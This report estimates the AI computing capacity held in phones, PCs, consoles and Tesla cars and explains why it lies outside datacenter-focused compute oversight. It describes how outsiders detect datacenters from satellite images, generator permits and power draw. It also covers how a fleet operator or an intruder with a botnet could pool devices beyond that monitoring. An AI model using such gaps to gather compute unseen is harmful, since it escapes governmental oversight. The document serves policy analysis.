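# AI computing capacity in consumer devices, vehicles and robots, and its place outside datacenter oversight

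## What device fleets are and why AI oversight looks at datacenters

A device fleet is a large number of similar devices with many different owners, such as one manufacturer's phones, cars or household robots. Many of these devices now carry chips that run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A fleet operator is the company that can send software to every device in the fleet, usually the manufacturer. People who monitor AI development look mostly at datacenters, the industrial buildings where companies keep thousands of specialised chips, and no AI regulator counts the chips in phones, laptops and cars. How much that omission matters depends on how much computing capacity the fleets hold, how much of it could be used for a single task, and who could direct that use.

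Through its Chrome browser, Google has put an AI model on computers that it neither built nor owns. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how Chrome downloads, updates and deletes Gemini Nano, a language model that runs on the user's own computer. The download begins when a program first calls one of the browser's AI functions, and Chrome picks the version that suits the hardware. The computer scientist Alexander Hanff later complained that Chrome downloaded the model without asking. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirmed that the file exists after its reporter found more than four gigabytes of model data in a normally hidden folder on a Mac. The model serves the computer's user, and neither source describes Google using these computers for its own work.

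### Training, inference and the units of computing

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, by running it over large amounts of data and correcting its errors. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Both need a forward pass through the model for each piece of text, but training adds a backward pass to work out the corrections. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the hardware and data behind AI. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference per piece of text. It also uses an enormous amount of text, 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) in the case of the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. The chips must keep exchanging corrections during training,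 whereas chips answering one person's question don't need to exchange anything with chips answering someone else's unrelated question.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training it. But popular models run in a great many copies, so inference can still require a lot of computing in total. The paper cites an estimate from Nvidia that inference made up 80 to 90 percent of AI workloads, and an estimate of 90 percent from Amazon's cloud business.

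Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Sastry and colleagues use an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. They also assume that an H100, the Nvidia datacenter chip that became the standard for AI work in 2023, runs at 30 percent of a peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s. On those figures, one H100 would need about 2,100 years to train GPT-4, and a cluster of 20,000 would need 39 days.

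Makers of consumer devices usually quote trillions of operations per second (TOPS) instead. These are low-precision operations, which use numbers stored in few bits and are therefore faster but less accurate. Microsoft's *NPU paves the way toward a more intelligent Windows* (2025) sets a minimum of 40 TOPS for the neural processing unit (NPU) in any laptop sold as a Copilot+ PC. An NPU is a part of the processor built for AI models.

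To compare such a laptop with a datacenter one needs a common unit, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, at its peak, by the same figure for an H100. The H100's figure is 1,979 trillion, or 1,979 TOPS. For a laptop that just meets Microsoft's minimum:

1,979 TOPS ÷ 40 TOPS per laptop ≈ 49.5 laptops

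About 50 of these laptops therefore equal one H100 on paper. Nvidia advertises 3,958 TOPS for the H100, which applies only when the chip can skip half of its multiplications because they involve zeros. Most work does not allow that, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of datacenters halves the figure. Using the advertised figure would give 99 laptops instead.

Colossus 2, a site in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, is the largest AI datacenter by computing capacity in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. It holds 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the capacity of 55 million minimum-specification Copilot+ laptops. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, equal to roughly a billion such laptops.

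These are all nominal capacities, meaning the number of devices times the peak speed of each, with no deductions. Epoch AI warns that paper specifications are an imperfect guide to performance even for datacenter chips. The gap between specifications and performance is wider for devices in people's homes and pockets. A laptop may be asleep or overheat under steady load, its owner may refuse to let it be used, and its home internet connection is far slower than the cables inside a datacenter. TOPS figures also leave out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, which often limits how fast a model produces text. Usable capacity is what remains after these deductions.

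### Why computing power became a target for oversight

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, set out the usual argument for monitoring computing power in February 2024. Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, computing power and people to combine them. The computation used to train notable models had doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and developers kept paying for more because it kept producing more capable models. A government that knows who has a great deal of computing power therefore knows roughly who can build the most capable systems. They argue that governments can in practice find out who has it, because computing power has four properties that data, algorithms and finished models mostly lack.

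Computing power is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, drawing tens of megawatts or more, in a building that needs cooling, permits and a grid connection. Computing power is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by cutting its power. Nobody can do this with an algorithm once it is public. The paper's example is the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Computing power is quantifiable too, since anyone with access can count chips and look up their speed and memory, while a research team's talent can't be measured this way. Finally, few companies make the hardware. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced types of chips, all of which relied on lithography machines from one Dutch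 company, ASML, and Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of datacenter graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of AI chip.

Device fleets share some of these properties. Phones are at least as easy to count as datacenter chips, because their makers announce sales. Their supply chain is also concentrated, but this is of limited use for oversight. By the paper's estimate, datacenter AI chips made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, so a factory control that also covered consumer chips would apply to nearly all of them. Fleets differ most from datacenters in detectability, since a million phones don't share a building or power line. Excludability is also more complicated, because a datacenter's operator decides what runs on its chips, while a phone's owner can turn it off but the manufacturer controls its updates.

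More recent work still rests on the same case. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, repeats the claim that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, then asks what regulators can verify. Some of the rules Ansari reviews apply only above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation or hardware. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. *Beyond Training*, a paper from September 2026, calls current practice "a governance of training" and looks for ways to oversee inference as well. But it rates only commercial providers and treats models on consumer hardware as a limit of its coverage.

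### How outsiders find a datacenter

Large datacenters have physical signs that let a small research group find and measure them without the owner's help. Epoch AI searches commercial satellite images for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI datacenter from a warehouse. In one case, its researchers had read only that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found buildings there, and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Local permits provide details missing from the images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a company normally has to apply for a permit to install them, and the application shows how many there are and how much power they supply.

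Power draw is the hardest sign to hide. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, while New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The largest site by power, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, is in New Carlisle, Indiana, and draws 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. Smaller projects are harder to detect this way. Ansari notes that training BLOOM, a language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or about one seven-thousandth of New Carlisle's draw. Electricity figures alone also do not show whether a site is training AI or running a climate simulation.

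Purchases can also be traced. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Sellers report their revenue every quarter, and researchers can use it to estimate the number of chips sold. Sastry and colleagues rate the detectability of computing power as high and that of talent as medium.

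Epoch AI estimates that its datacenter database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The database often misses sites below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard building can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside to help identify it. Even a complete map of the buildings would not show who rents the machines or what they run. Consumer devices are missing because nobody set out to include them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its count of chip sales excludes gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars from the Nvidia figures.

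### The exception for consumer hardware

In their 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues recommended excluding small-scale and consumer hardware from most controls, because computing runs through most of modern life and monitoring all of it would expose a great deal of private activity. They thought this exclusion would do little to weaken oversight, even though they expected phones to hold a large amount of capacity for inference. The most powerful models need chips with very fast connections between them, which phones lack. They also expected that no single actor could control most of the capacity in phones, because it is spread among so many owners.

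The second reason is weaker than the first, because an actor who wanted a large pool of devices would not need most of the world's phones. One manufacturer's fleet might be enough, and one company already has the means to control it. Counting devices would show whether any one fleet is large enough, but the paper does not include a count.

The paper also noted a risk that consumer and AI hardware would become "less separable over time". It identified no basic barrier to training a model on many linked gaming GPUs, either in a dedicated cluster or scattered across the internet, though it judged the scattered version "currently technically infeasible". It added that the loss of efficiency might not deter a motivated actor, and that governments might then have to rely more on other tools. The feasibility judgment is now out of date, because developers have trained models with billions of parameters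 over the internet, as Epoch AI reported in December 2025.

### Who could pool a fleet

Three kinds of party could put many devices to work on one task, and they face different obstacles. The first is the devices' owners, who may agree to lend their machines' spare computing time to a shared project. This is called volunteer computing. Epoch AI names Folding@home, which simulates protein movements for drug research, as the largest such project to date. Its organisers can use only what people choose to give, and anyone can leave at any moment.

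A fleet operator already has a channel to every device, and owners are used to updates arriving through it, so it does not have to recruit them one at a time. Customer contracts, the law, and the anger of people who find their battery drained or their car computing for someone else hold the operator back more than technical limits do. The complaint about Chrome, over disk space and consent, arose even though Google had only installed a feature meant for the user.

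An intruder has no permission to use the devices and no existing channel to them, so must break in. A botnet is a large group of devices that one party has infected and controls without their owners' consent. Sastry and colleagues mentioned intruders only briefly, and thought that a chip's rightful holder could easily expel them after noticing unusual energy or computing use. That is plausible in a datacenter, where staff monitor both, but hardly anyone monitors them on a home computer or a parked car. An intruder might also break into the fleet operator's update system instead of the devices, and could then reach the same devices as the manufacturer without having the manufacturer's reasons for restraint.

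## How much AI capacity sits in personal computers and phones

One formula gives the nominal capacity of any group of devices:

H100-equivalents = number of devices × TOPS per device ÷ 1,979

Nvidia publishes the H100's speed, but the other two inputs, the number of devices in use and the speed of each, are harder to estimate. Sales figures include devices that people no longer use, and a label such as "AI PC" covers chips whose speeds differ by a factor of ten or more.

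### An estimate for American computers

Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, estimated that the laptops and desktops already in American homes and offices could add 30 to 40 percent to the country's capacity for inference. A Stanford University research group published the essay in November 2025. It is partly advocacy. Its authors want the United States to compete with China by answering easy questions on people's own machines, because new datacenters have to wait years for grid connections and permits. The capacity estimate itself is simple:

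70 million computers × 150 TOPS = 10.5 billion TOPS

14 million datacenter chips × 2,000 TOPS = 28 billion TOPS

10.5 billion ÷ 28 billion = 37.5 percent

At 2,000 TOPS per H100, the computers come to 5.25 million H100-equivalents, nearly five times the capacity of Colossus 2.

Dunnmon and colleagues based their count of 70 million on households. Of the roughly 133 million households in the United States, about 115 million own at least one desktop or laptop. After allowing for second machines and for computers in workplaces and schools, they put the total at 200 to 220 million computers. They estimate that about a third of these can run AI models at a useful speed: 40 million Macs with Apple's own processors, 20 to 25 million machines with Nvidia's RTX graphics processors, and 10 to 15 million others with an NPU from Intel or AMD. The sum is 70 to 80 million, and they used the lower figure.

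The Mac figure is the least certain of the three. Macs account for 28.5 percent of American desktop web traffic, which would imply 60 million Macs. Dunnmon and colleagues cut this to 40 million because traffic tends to overstate the number of Macs. A separate estimate, of 100.4 million Mac users worldwide with 40.3 percent in the United States, also gives 40 million. But that estimate includes older Macs with Intel processors, so the number with Apple's processors should be somewhat lower. For RTX machines, Dunnmon and colleagues multiplied Nvidia's figure of more than 100 million in use worldwide by the American share of computer sales, about a quarter. They scaled Intel's forecast of AI PC shipments in the same way, then subtracted machines already counted as RTX computers.

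The average speed of 150 TOPS is much less well supported. Dunnmon and colleagues say only that such computers deliver on the order of 100 TOPS, and take 150 as a central value. If the 40 million Macs and 10 million NPU computers in their mix each run at 40 TOPS, Microsoft's minimum for a Copilot+ PC, together they supply 2 billion TOPS. To bring the average to 150, the 20 million RTX machines would have to supply another 8.5 billion, or 425 TOPS each. The fastest desktop cards exceed that, but it is a high average for a group that includes laptops and cards several years old. Macs can also run models on their graphics cores, which would lower the required RTX average a little.

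More cautious speeds lower the estimate a great deal. If the Macs and NPU computers run at 20 TOPS, to allow for older models, and the RTX machines at 100 TOPS, the same 70 million computers supply 3 billion TOPS, an average of 43 TOPS each. The total is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of the Stanford figure for datacenters. Uncertainty about speed therefore affects the estimate much more than whether the true count is 70 or 80 million.

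### The datacenter side of the comparison

The figure of 14 million American datacenter chips looks high at first next to Epoch AI's worldwide figures. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating if chips take one quarter to install, or 12 million if they take two.

But most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the American share of all AI computing capacity since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent. Seventy-two percent of 20 million is 14.4 million, almost exactly the Stanford figure. The match is partly luck, because the two figures count chips differently. Dunnmon and colleagues started from an outside estimate of 14.31 million accelerators of all kinds and treated every one as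 an H100. Epoch AI weights chips by speed, so a Google TPU v5e counts as 0.2 H100-equivalents and an Nvidia B200 as 2.5. Epoch AI's figures are also uncertain, since most of its ranges for individual chips run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

Counting only the datacenter chips in operation, rather than all those sold, makes the devices look larger by comparison. Seventy-two percent of 16 million is 11.5 million, and the Stanford computers would equal 46 percent of that. With the longer installation time, they would equal 61 percent of the operating total. The datacenter total used in the Stanford comparison therefore did not make the devices look too large, at least for the end of 2025.

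### How quickly the ratio falls

Datacenter capacity grows far faster than the stock of personal computers. Epoch AI has published several growth rates, which differ mainly in the period they cover. Its older trend, fitted to quarterly chip sales since 2022, is 3.3 times a year (90 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). That period includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew at a rate of about six times a year. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that total capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year.

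The world total at the end of 2026 can be estimated in two ways. Multiplying the end-2025 stock of 20 million H100-equivalents by 2.6 gives 52 million. The other estimate adds 2026 sales to that stock. The stock tripled during 2025, so companies must have added about 13 million that year. If they added 2.5 times as many in 2026, or 33 million, the total is 53 million. Both estimates count chips sold, some of which will still be waiting for installation.

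If the computers in the Stanford estimate stayed the same while datacenter capacity grew 2.6 times a year, their share would fall from 37.5 percent to 14 percent in one year and below 6 percent in two. At the older rate of 3.3 times, it would fall to 11 percent after one year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, equal to 38 percent of the Stanford total for all AI-capable computers in the country.

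Personal computers will get faster as people replace old machines. Only 14 percent of computers sold worldwide in the second quarter of 2024 were AI-capable, so there is room for growth. But the number of computers limits that growth. If all 210 million American computers reached 150 TOPS, they would hold 15.75 million H100-equivalents, three times the Stanford figure. Datacenter capacity triples in little more than a year. After that, personal computers could keep pace only if each new generation of laptops was several times faster than the last.

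H100-equivalents also understate the datacenters' progress. Li found that datacenter capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks with a lot of text in memory, grew 4.6-fold in the year when raw capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer datacenter chips have gained memory bandwidth faster than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that total memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year and computing capacity 3.4-fold. The devices' share of capacity for work that depends on memory is therefore shrinking faster than the TOPS figures suggest.

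### From 37.5 percent more hardware to two to four times the output

Dunnmon and colleagues also made a larger claim, that using these computers would raise "gross domestic intelligence" two to four times. They define this as intelligence per watt multiplied by power. Power is the electricity a country can deliver to AI chips or the amount its chips could draw, whichever is smaller. They calculate the gain by counting how many questions the country's machines can answer in a given time.

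In their calculation, a datacenter runs a large model that uses 22 billion parameters for each token, and personal computers run a small one that uses 3.6 billion, so an answer from the small model takes about one sixth of the computation. The calculation also uses a finding from earlier tests that small models can correctly answer 88.7 percent of ordinary one-question chat and reasoning requests. A program called a router sends each question to one of the two models. If the router identifies 60 percent of the questions the small model can answer correctly, the calculated gain is 2.1 times. The gain rises to 3.2 times at 80 percent but falls to 2.6 times with a perfect router, because the personal computers then receive more questions than they can handle.

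The upper end of their range is too high for these assumptions. If datacenters and personal computers both work at full capacity, and the computers add 40 percent to the hardware, the most they can answer together is:

1 + 0.40 × 6.1 = 3.4 times the original number of questions

Most of the gain also comes from the small model and would be available without any personal computers. If the datacenter ran both models itself, with a perfect router, the average question would take 0.113 + 0.887 ÷ 6.1 = 0.26 times as much computation, and the datacenter could answer 3.9 times as many questions. Personal computers could then add at most another 37.5 percent. That is the relevant Stanford figure for judging how much capacity lies outside datacenters, because the gain of two to four times mostly reflects how much less computation small models need.

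### Phones, consoles and gaming cards

Dunnmon and colleagues did not cover phones, tablets or consoles. Extending their method to these devices, and to the whole world, requires round-number assumptions instead of a count. Comparing a low and a high case at least shows how much the result depends on those assumptions.

Phone makers ship roughly 1.2 billion smartphones a year. If people keep a phone for three to four years, 3.6 to 4.8 billion of these are in use. Many are cheap or old models with a slow neural processor or none, so the calculation needs the share with a capable one, meaning 30 TOPS or more. The low case assumes that 20 percent of phones qualify and average 30 TOPS:

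3.6 billion × 0.20 × 30 TOPS ÷ 1,979 ≈ 10.9 million H100-equivalents

The high case assumes that 40 percent of 4.8 billion phones run at 45 TOPS, slightly above the minimum for a Copilot+ laptop, and gives 43.7 million. Most of the fourfold difference comes from the number of capable phones. The estimates could also be off because makers may quote TOPS for different number formats. Chips usually perform twice as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so a phone whose maker quoted its 4-bit speed would count for twice as much as it should.

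The Stanford estimate already includes gaming graphics cards, as RTX machines, so adding them again would count them twice. The low and high cases here both use Nvidia's worldwide figure of 100 million, at 100 TOPS each in the low case and 400 in the high case. The higher speed is close to the average implied by the Stanford estimate. The 100 million figure leaves out gaming cards from AMD and Intel. It also covers a wide range of speeds, from modest laptop chips to a few desktop cards fast enough to fall under export rules.

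Consoles have graphics processors that can run AI models, although most have no separate NPU. Their scale can be roughly estimated from 100 to 150 million current-generation consoles at 20 to 50 TOPS each. For Macs and NPU computers, the low case combines 100 million Macs with about 40 million NPU computers worldwide, a figure scaled up from the American count. The high case combines 100 million Macs with 100 million AI PCs, without removing any overlap.

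| Devices worldwide | Low case | Million H100-equivalents | High case | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macs and NPU computers | 140 million × 20 TOPS | 1.4 | 200 million × 40 TOPS | 4.0 |
| Computers with RTX graphics | 100 million × 100 TOPS | 5.1 | 100 million × 400 TOPS | 20.2 |
| Phones | 720 million × 30 TOPS | 10.9 | 1,920 million × 45 TOPS | 43.7 |
| Game consoles | 100 million × 20 TOPS | 1.0 | 150 million × 50 TOPS | 3.8 |
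| Total | | 18.4 | | 71.7 |

The totals equal about 35 percent and 140 percent of the 52 million H100-equivalents that chip companies will have sold for datacenters by the end of 2026. In theory, then, the world's consumer devices have broadly similar AI capacity to its datacenters. Phones account for about 60 percent of each total, but they also lose the most capacity after deductions for battery, heat, memory and idle time. Each RTX computer matters more than a phone because it is several times faster and has a power cable and a fan.

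### A cross-check from chip production

Chip manufacturing figures are consistent with consumer devices holding this much capacity. Factories make processors on thin silicon discs called wafers, then cut each wafer into individual chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used only about 12 percent of the world's most advanced wafers in 2025, those made with the 3- to 5-nanometre processes that current AI chips need. Most of the advanced wafers went into other products. The same four companies used more than 90 percent of the high-bandwidth memory and of the specialised packaging that joins memory to processor, and shortages of both limited the supply of AI chips.

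Sastry and colleagues gave a figure of less than 1 percent for 2022, but they counted chips, while the 12 percent is based on wafers. An AI chip takes up far more of a wafer than a phone processor does, so the difference between the two figures does not show growth.

The other 88 percent of wafers would have been enough to supply the high case for phones. Epoch AI puts total supply at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, so that share is about 2.8 to 3.1 million. The high case requires 480 million capable phones a year, or 40 percent of shipments. If each phone processor measures about one square centimetre, a wafer yields perhaps 500, and the phones would need 960,000 wafers, about a third of that share.

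Wafer shares are a much weaker measure of computing capacity. The AI chip designers' 12 percent is about 400,000 wafers, and the world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or roughly 33 for each of those wafers. A wafer of five hundred phone processors, at 30 to 45 TOPS each, provides between 8 and 11 H100-equivalents. Most of an AI chip's area is used for the arithmetic that models need, while a phone processor also needs area for graphics, the camera and general computing. The 88 percent therefore does not mean that consumer devices received seven times as much AI capacity as datacenters.

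Epoch AI's finding also doesn't show who used those wafers. Some went into phones and laptops, but others went into ordinary server processors and AI chips from smaller designers. The finding covers about one year of production, while the devices in the table accumulated over several years. It also excludes the less advanced production lines that supplied many of the consoles and older gaming cards. The cross-check therefore makes a large stock of capable phones plausible but can't be used to estimate its size.

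### How much one company's devices hold

World totals combine devices from many manufacturers, so the capacity of one maker's fleet better indicates how much a single company could direct. At 30 TOPS each, 73 million phones match the 1.1 million H100-equivalents of Colossus 2, the largest AI datacenter. Apple and Samsung each sell well over that many phones a year, although many of Samsung's are cheaper models with slower chips. If one maker had 300 million 30-TOPS phones in use, their combined capacity would be 4.5 million H100-equivalents, about four times that of Colossus 2.

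Apple's Macs form a smaller fleet. The 40 million in the United States hold 400,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents if each Mac provides 20 to 40 TOPS, or 3 million if each provides the Stanford average of 150 TOPS. Computers with RTX graphics hold more than the Macs, but their fleet operator is less clear because several companies can send updates to the same computer. Nvidia supplies the graphics software, Microsoft usually supplies the operating system, and a third company may have built the machine.

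## How much AI capacity sits in vehicles and robots

Tesla's fleet has one clear operator, because Tesla builds the cars, designs the AI computers that help drive them, and sends out the software for both. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has suggested several times since 2024 that these computers could run AI models for other people while the cars are parked.

### Musk's proposal

Musk raised the idea on Tesla's earnings call in April 2024. Stumpf (2024), in *Tesla Wants To Turn Cars Into 'Amazon Web Services' On Wheels*, quoted him at length. Musk compared the plan to Amazon's cloud business. In his account, Amazon had bought enough computers for its busiest days, found them idle for the rest of the year, and began renting them out. Tesla's cars also carry computers that do nothing most of the time. He imagined a future fleet with about a kilowatt of inference computing in each car:

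100 million cars × 1 kilowatt = 100 gigawatts

The cars would run inference but not training, and only when they were not moving. Musk described the capital cost as "shared by the entire world" because customers would already have bought the hardware, and said that owners might get a small profit. Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's driving software, suggested that the cars could use language models to process large batches of documents for companies.

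Musk repeated the idea with the same numbers in October 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says idling Tesla cars could create massive 100-million-vehicle strong computer*, he raised it after an analyst asked about plans to build more cars. He wondered whether AI5, Tesla's next chip, might be "too much intelligence for a car". He said "bored" cars could join a distributed inference fleet, and that their cooling and power conversion were already taken care of. EVXL's *Tesla's Parked Fleet as Global AI Network* notes that he did not mention paying owners this time.

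At its maximum, Musk's fleet would draw 100 gigawatts, about 1.8 times the average draw of all the world's datacenters in 2025. The International Energy Agency put the datacenters' electricity use that year at about 485 terawatt-hours, an average of 55 gigawatts. If each car worked half the hours of the year, the fleet would average 50 gigawatts, slightly less than the datacenters.

### The Teslas that exist

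Tesla had delivered 9.7 million cars since its founding, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). According to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), it delivered another 486,532 in the third quarter, for a total of about 10.2 million. Owners have scrapped some of these, so the number on the road is lower.

The cars have different computers depending on their age. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that cars built from early 2019 through early 2023 have Hardware 3 (HW3). Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) puts the number of HW3 cars at roughly 4 million. Tesla had sold a little over half a million cars before early 2019, with computers too weak to count here. The remaining 5.6 million or so should have Hardware 4, which Tesla now calls AI4.

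Tesla's HW3 computer performs 144 TOPS. Tesla has not published a figure for AI4, and estimates differ by a factor of two. Stumpf reports an estimate of 245 TOPS at 100 watts, based on known parts and data that an independent hacker extracted. TrendForce reports that AI5 will reach 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS, five times the speed of AI4, which implies 400 to 500 TOPS for AI4. The estimates would agree if 245 TOPS were the speed of one of the AI4 computer's two main chips, but Stumpf gives it as the speed of the whole computer.

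| Computer | Cars | TOPS per car | Memory bandwidth | Power | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HW3 | 4.0 million | 144 | about 48 GB/s | under 100 W | 0.29 |
| AI4, low estimate | 5.6 million | 245 | 384 GB/s | 100 W | 0.69 |
| AI4, high estimate | 5.6 million | 500 | 384 GB/s | uncertain | 1.41 |
| AI5 | none yet | 2,000 to 2,500 | 768 to 1,536 GB/s | up to 800 W | 0 |

The fleet's nominal capacity is therefore between 1.0 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.1 million of Colossus 2. The *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists two Tesla training sites in Texas, one still starting up, with a combined capacity of about 230,000 H100-equivalents. On paper, Tesla's customers own four to seven times as much AI capacity as those two sites, which helps explain why the idea appeals to Musk.

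HW3 cars contribute less than their TOPS suggest. Their memory bandwidth is one eighth of AI4's. In April 2026, Musk called bandwidth "the choke point" for inference and admitted that HW3 could not support unsupervised driving. He proposed small factories to refit the roughly 4 million cars. Giving them all AI4 computers would add between 200,000 and 720,000 H100-equivalents to the fleet. But Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company passed over a question about the upgrade in October, and that nobody else mentioned it during the call.

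### The gap between the fleet and the proposal

If the 9.6 million HW3 and AI4 cars each drew 100 watts for computing, they would draw 0.96 gigawatts together. Musk's figure is about 104 times as high. Roughly a factor of ten comes from the number of cars, and another from the power each computer draws.

Tesla built 464,391 cars in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 1.86 million a year. At that rate, it would need another 48 years to have 100 million cars on the road, even if none were ever scrapped. Musk said in October 2025 that Tesla should be able to reach 3 million a year within 24 months. At that higher rate, it would need 30 years.

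AI5 could close most of the second part of the gap. Alvarez (2026) estimates in *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip* that an AI5 system could draw up to about 800 watts under heavy load, not far from Musk's figure of one kilowatt. A hundred million cars with AI5 would hold between 101 and 126 million H100-equivalents, about twice the 52 million that chip companies will have sold for datacenters by the end of 2026. But datacenters would pass 126 million before the end of 2027 if their capacity kept growing at the latest rate of 2.6 times a year.

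The existing cars' computing capacity is shrinking relative to that of datacenters for the same reason. It equals between 2 and 3 percent of datacenter capacity at the end of 2026. New Teslas add between 240,000 and 490,000 H100-equivalents a year, while datacenters added about 33 million in 2026. After another year of growth at these rates, the cars' share would be between 0.9 and 1.6 percent.

### AI5 is late, and cars are not first in line

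Musk told investors in April 2024 that the design of AI5, the successor to AI4, was nearly complete and that the chip should be in cars toward the end of 2025. According to Electrek, Musk called the design finished in July 2025, but Tesla did not complete the tape-out, the step in which a designer sends the final design to the factory, until April 2026. Volume production of a car chip typically starts 12 to 18 months after tape-out, which would be between April and October 2027. TechNode (2026) also reports that full production should start in 2027. TSMC and Samsung will both make the chip, and Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* reports that Samsung's version reached tape-out several months after TSMC's.

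Musk said in April 2026 that AI5 would go into robots and datacenters instead of cars, because AI4 was good enough for cars. The cars will get an improved AI4 in 2027, with twice the memory but only about 10 percent more speed and bandwidth. This weakens the October 2025 version of the proposal, which was based on the surplus capacity of an AI5 car. Cars with the improved AI4 would still provide roughly a tenth of the kilowatt Musk assumed.

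### Digital Optimus in parked cars

In March 2026 Musk announced a different project, Digital Optimus, also called Macrohard, which is software for operating a computer. It takes in the screen as live video and controls the computer much as Tesla's driving software controls a car. Fortune (2026) describes it as a joint project of Tesla and xAI, Musk's AI company. In a March 12 post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says 'Digital Optimus' Works On All Tesla Cars* (2026), Musk wrote that it works in all cars with AI4, "so your car can do office work for you when not driving".

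"For you" means that the car would do office work for its owner. In 2024, Musk had talked instead about pooling many cars and selling their computing to other companies. A car that works for its owner is more like a second home computer, and it does not add to anyone else's capacity. But offering this feature would put general-purpose AI software on millions of cars, so Tesla would have less left to build if it later wanted to pool them.

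Teslarati reported that Musk expected the software to be ready for users in about six months, around September 2026. Tesla was more cautious in its quarterly updates. It wrote in the first-quarter update that it was "working on automating digital workloads", without mentioning parked cars, and it left Digital Optimus out of the AI and software page of the second-quarter update. Neither update describes customers' cars as a computing network. Lambert reports that Tesla took nine shareholder questions on the October call, on subjects such as robotaxis, the Optimus robot and factory production rates, but none about computing in parked cars. The claim that the software works in cars still rests on Musk's post.

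Tesla's more detailed plans are for machines that it would own, so it would not need car owners' permission to use them. StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the July call, records Musk describing "megapods", large boxes filled with pairs of AI4 computers and ordinary processors. Tesla would place many of them at its Supercharger stations, which he said have about 7 gigawatts of power. In March he had spoken of millions of such units. One million AI4 computers would provide 124,000 to 253,000 H100-equivalents.

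*EV charging company plans to deploy 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in pods* (Tyson, 2026) describes a similar plan by another company to put boxes of up to 48 datacenter GPUs each at charging sites across the United States. The boxes would use the sites' electrical capacity when few cars are charging. If each GPU only matched an H100, the 100,000 GPUs would have as much computing capacity as 400,000 to 800,000 parked Teslas with AI4. Both plans use the power supply built for electric cars, but not the computers in the cars. Each plan's boxes would also have fixed addresses and a single owner, so they would be easier to find than parked cars.

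### Battery, wear, connection and consent

Musk's main argument is that a car already has the power supply, cooling system and chips that make a datacenter expensive to build. It does, but somebody still has to buy the electricity every day.

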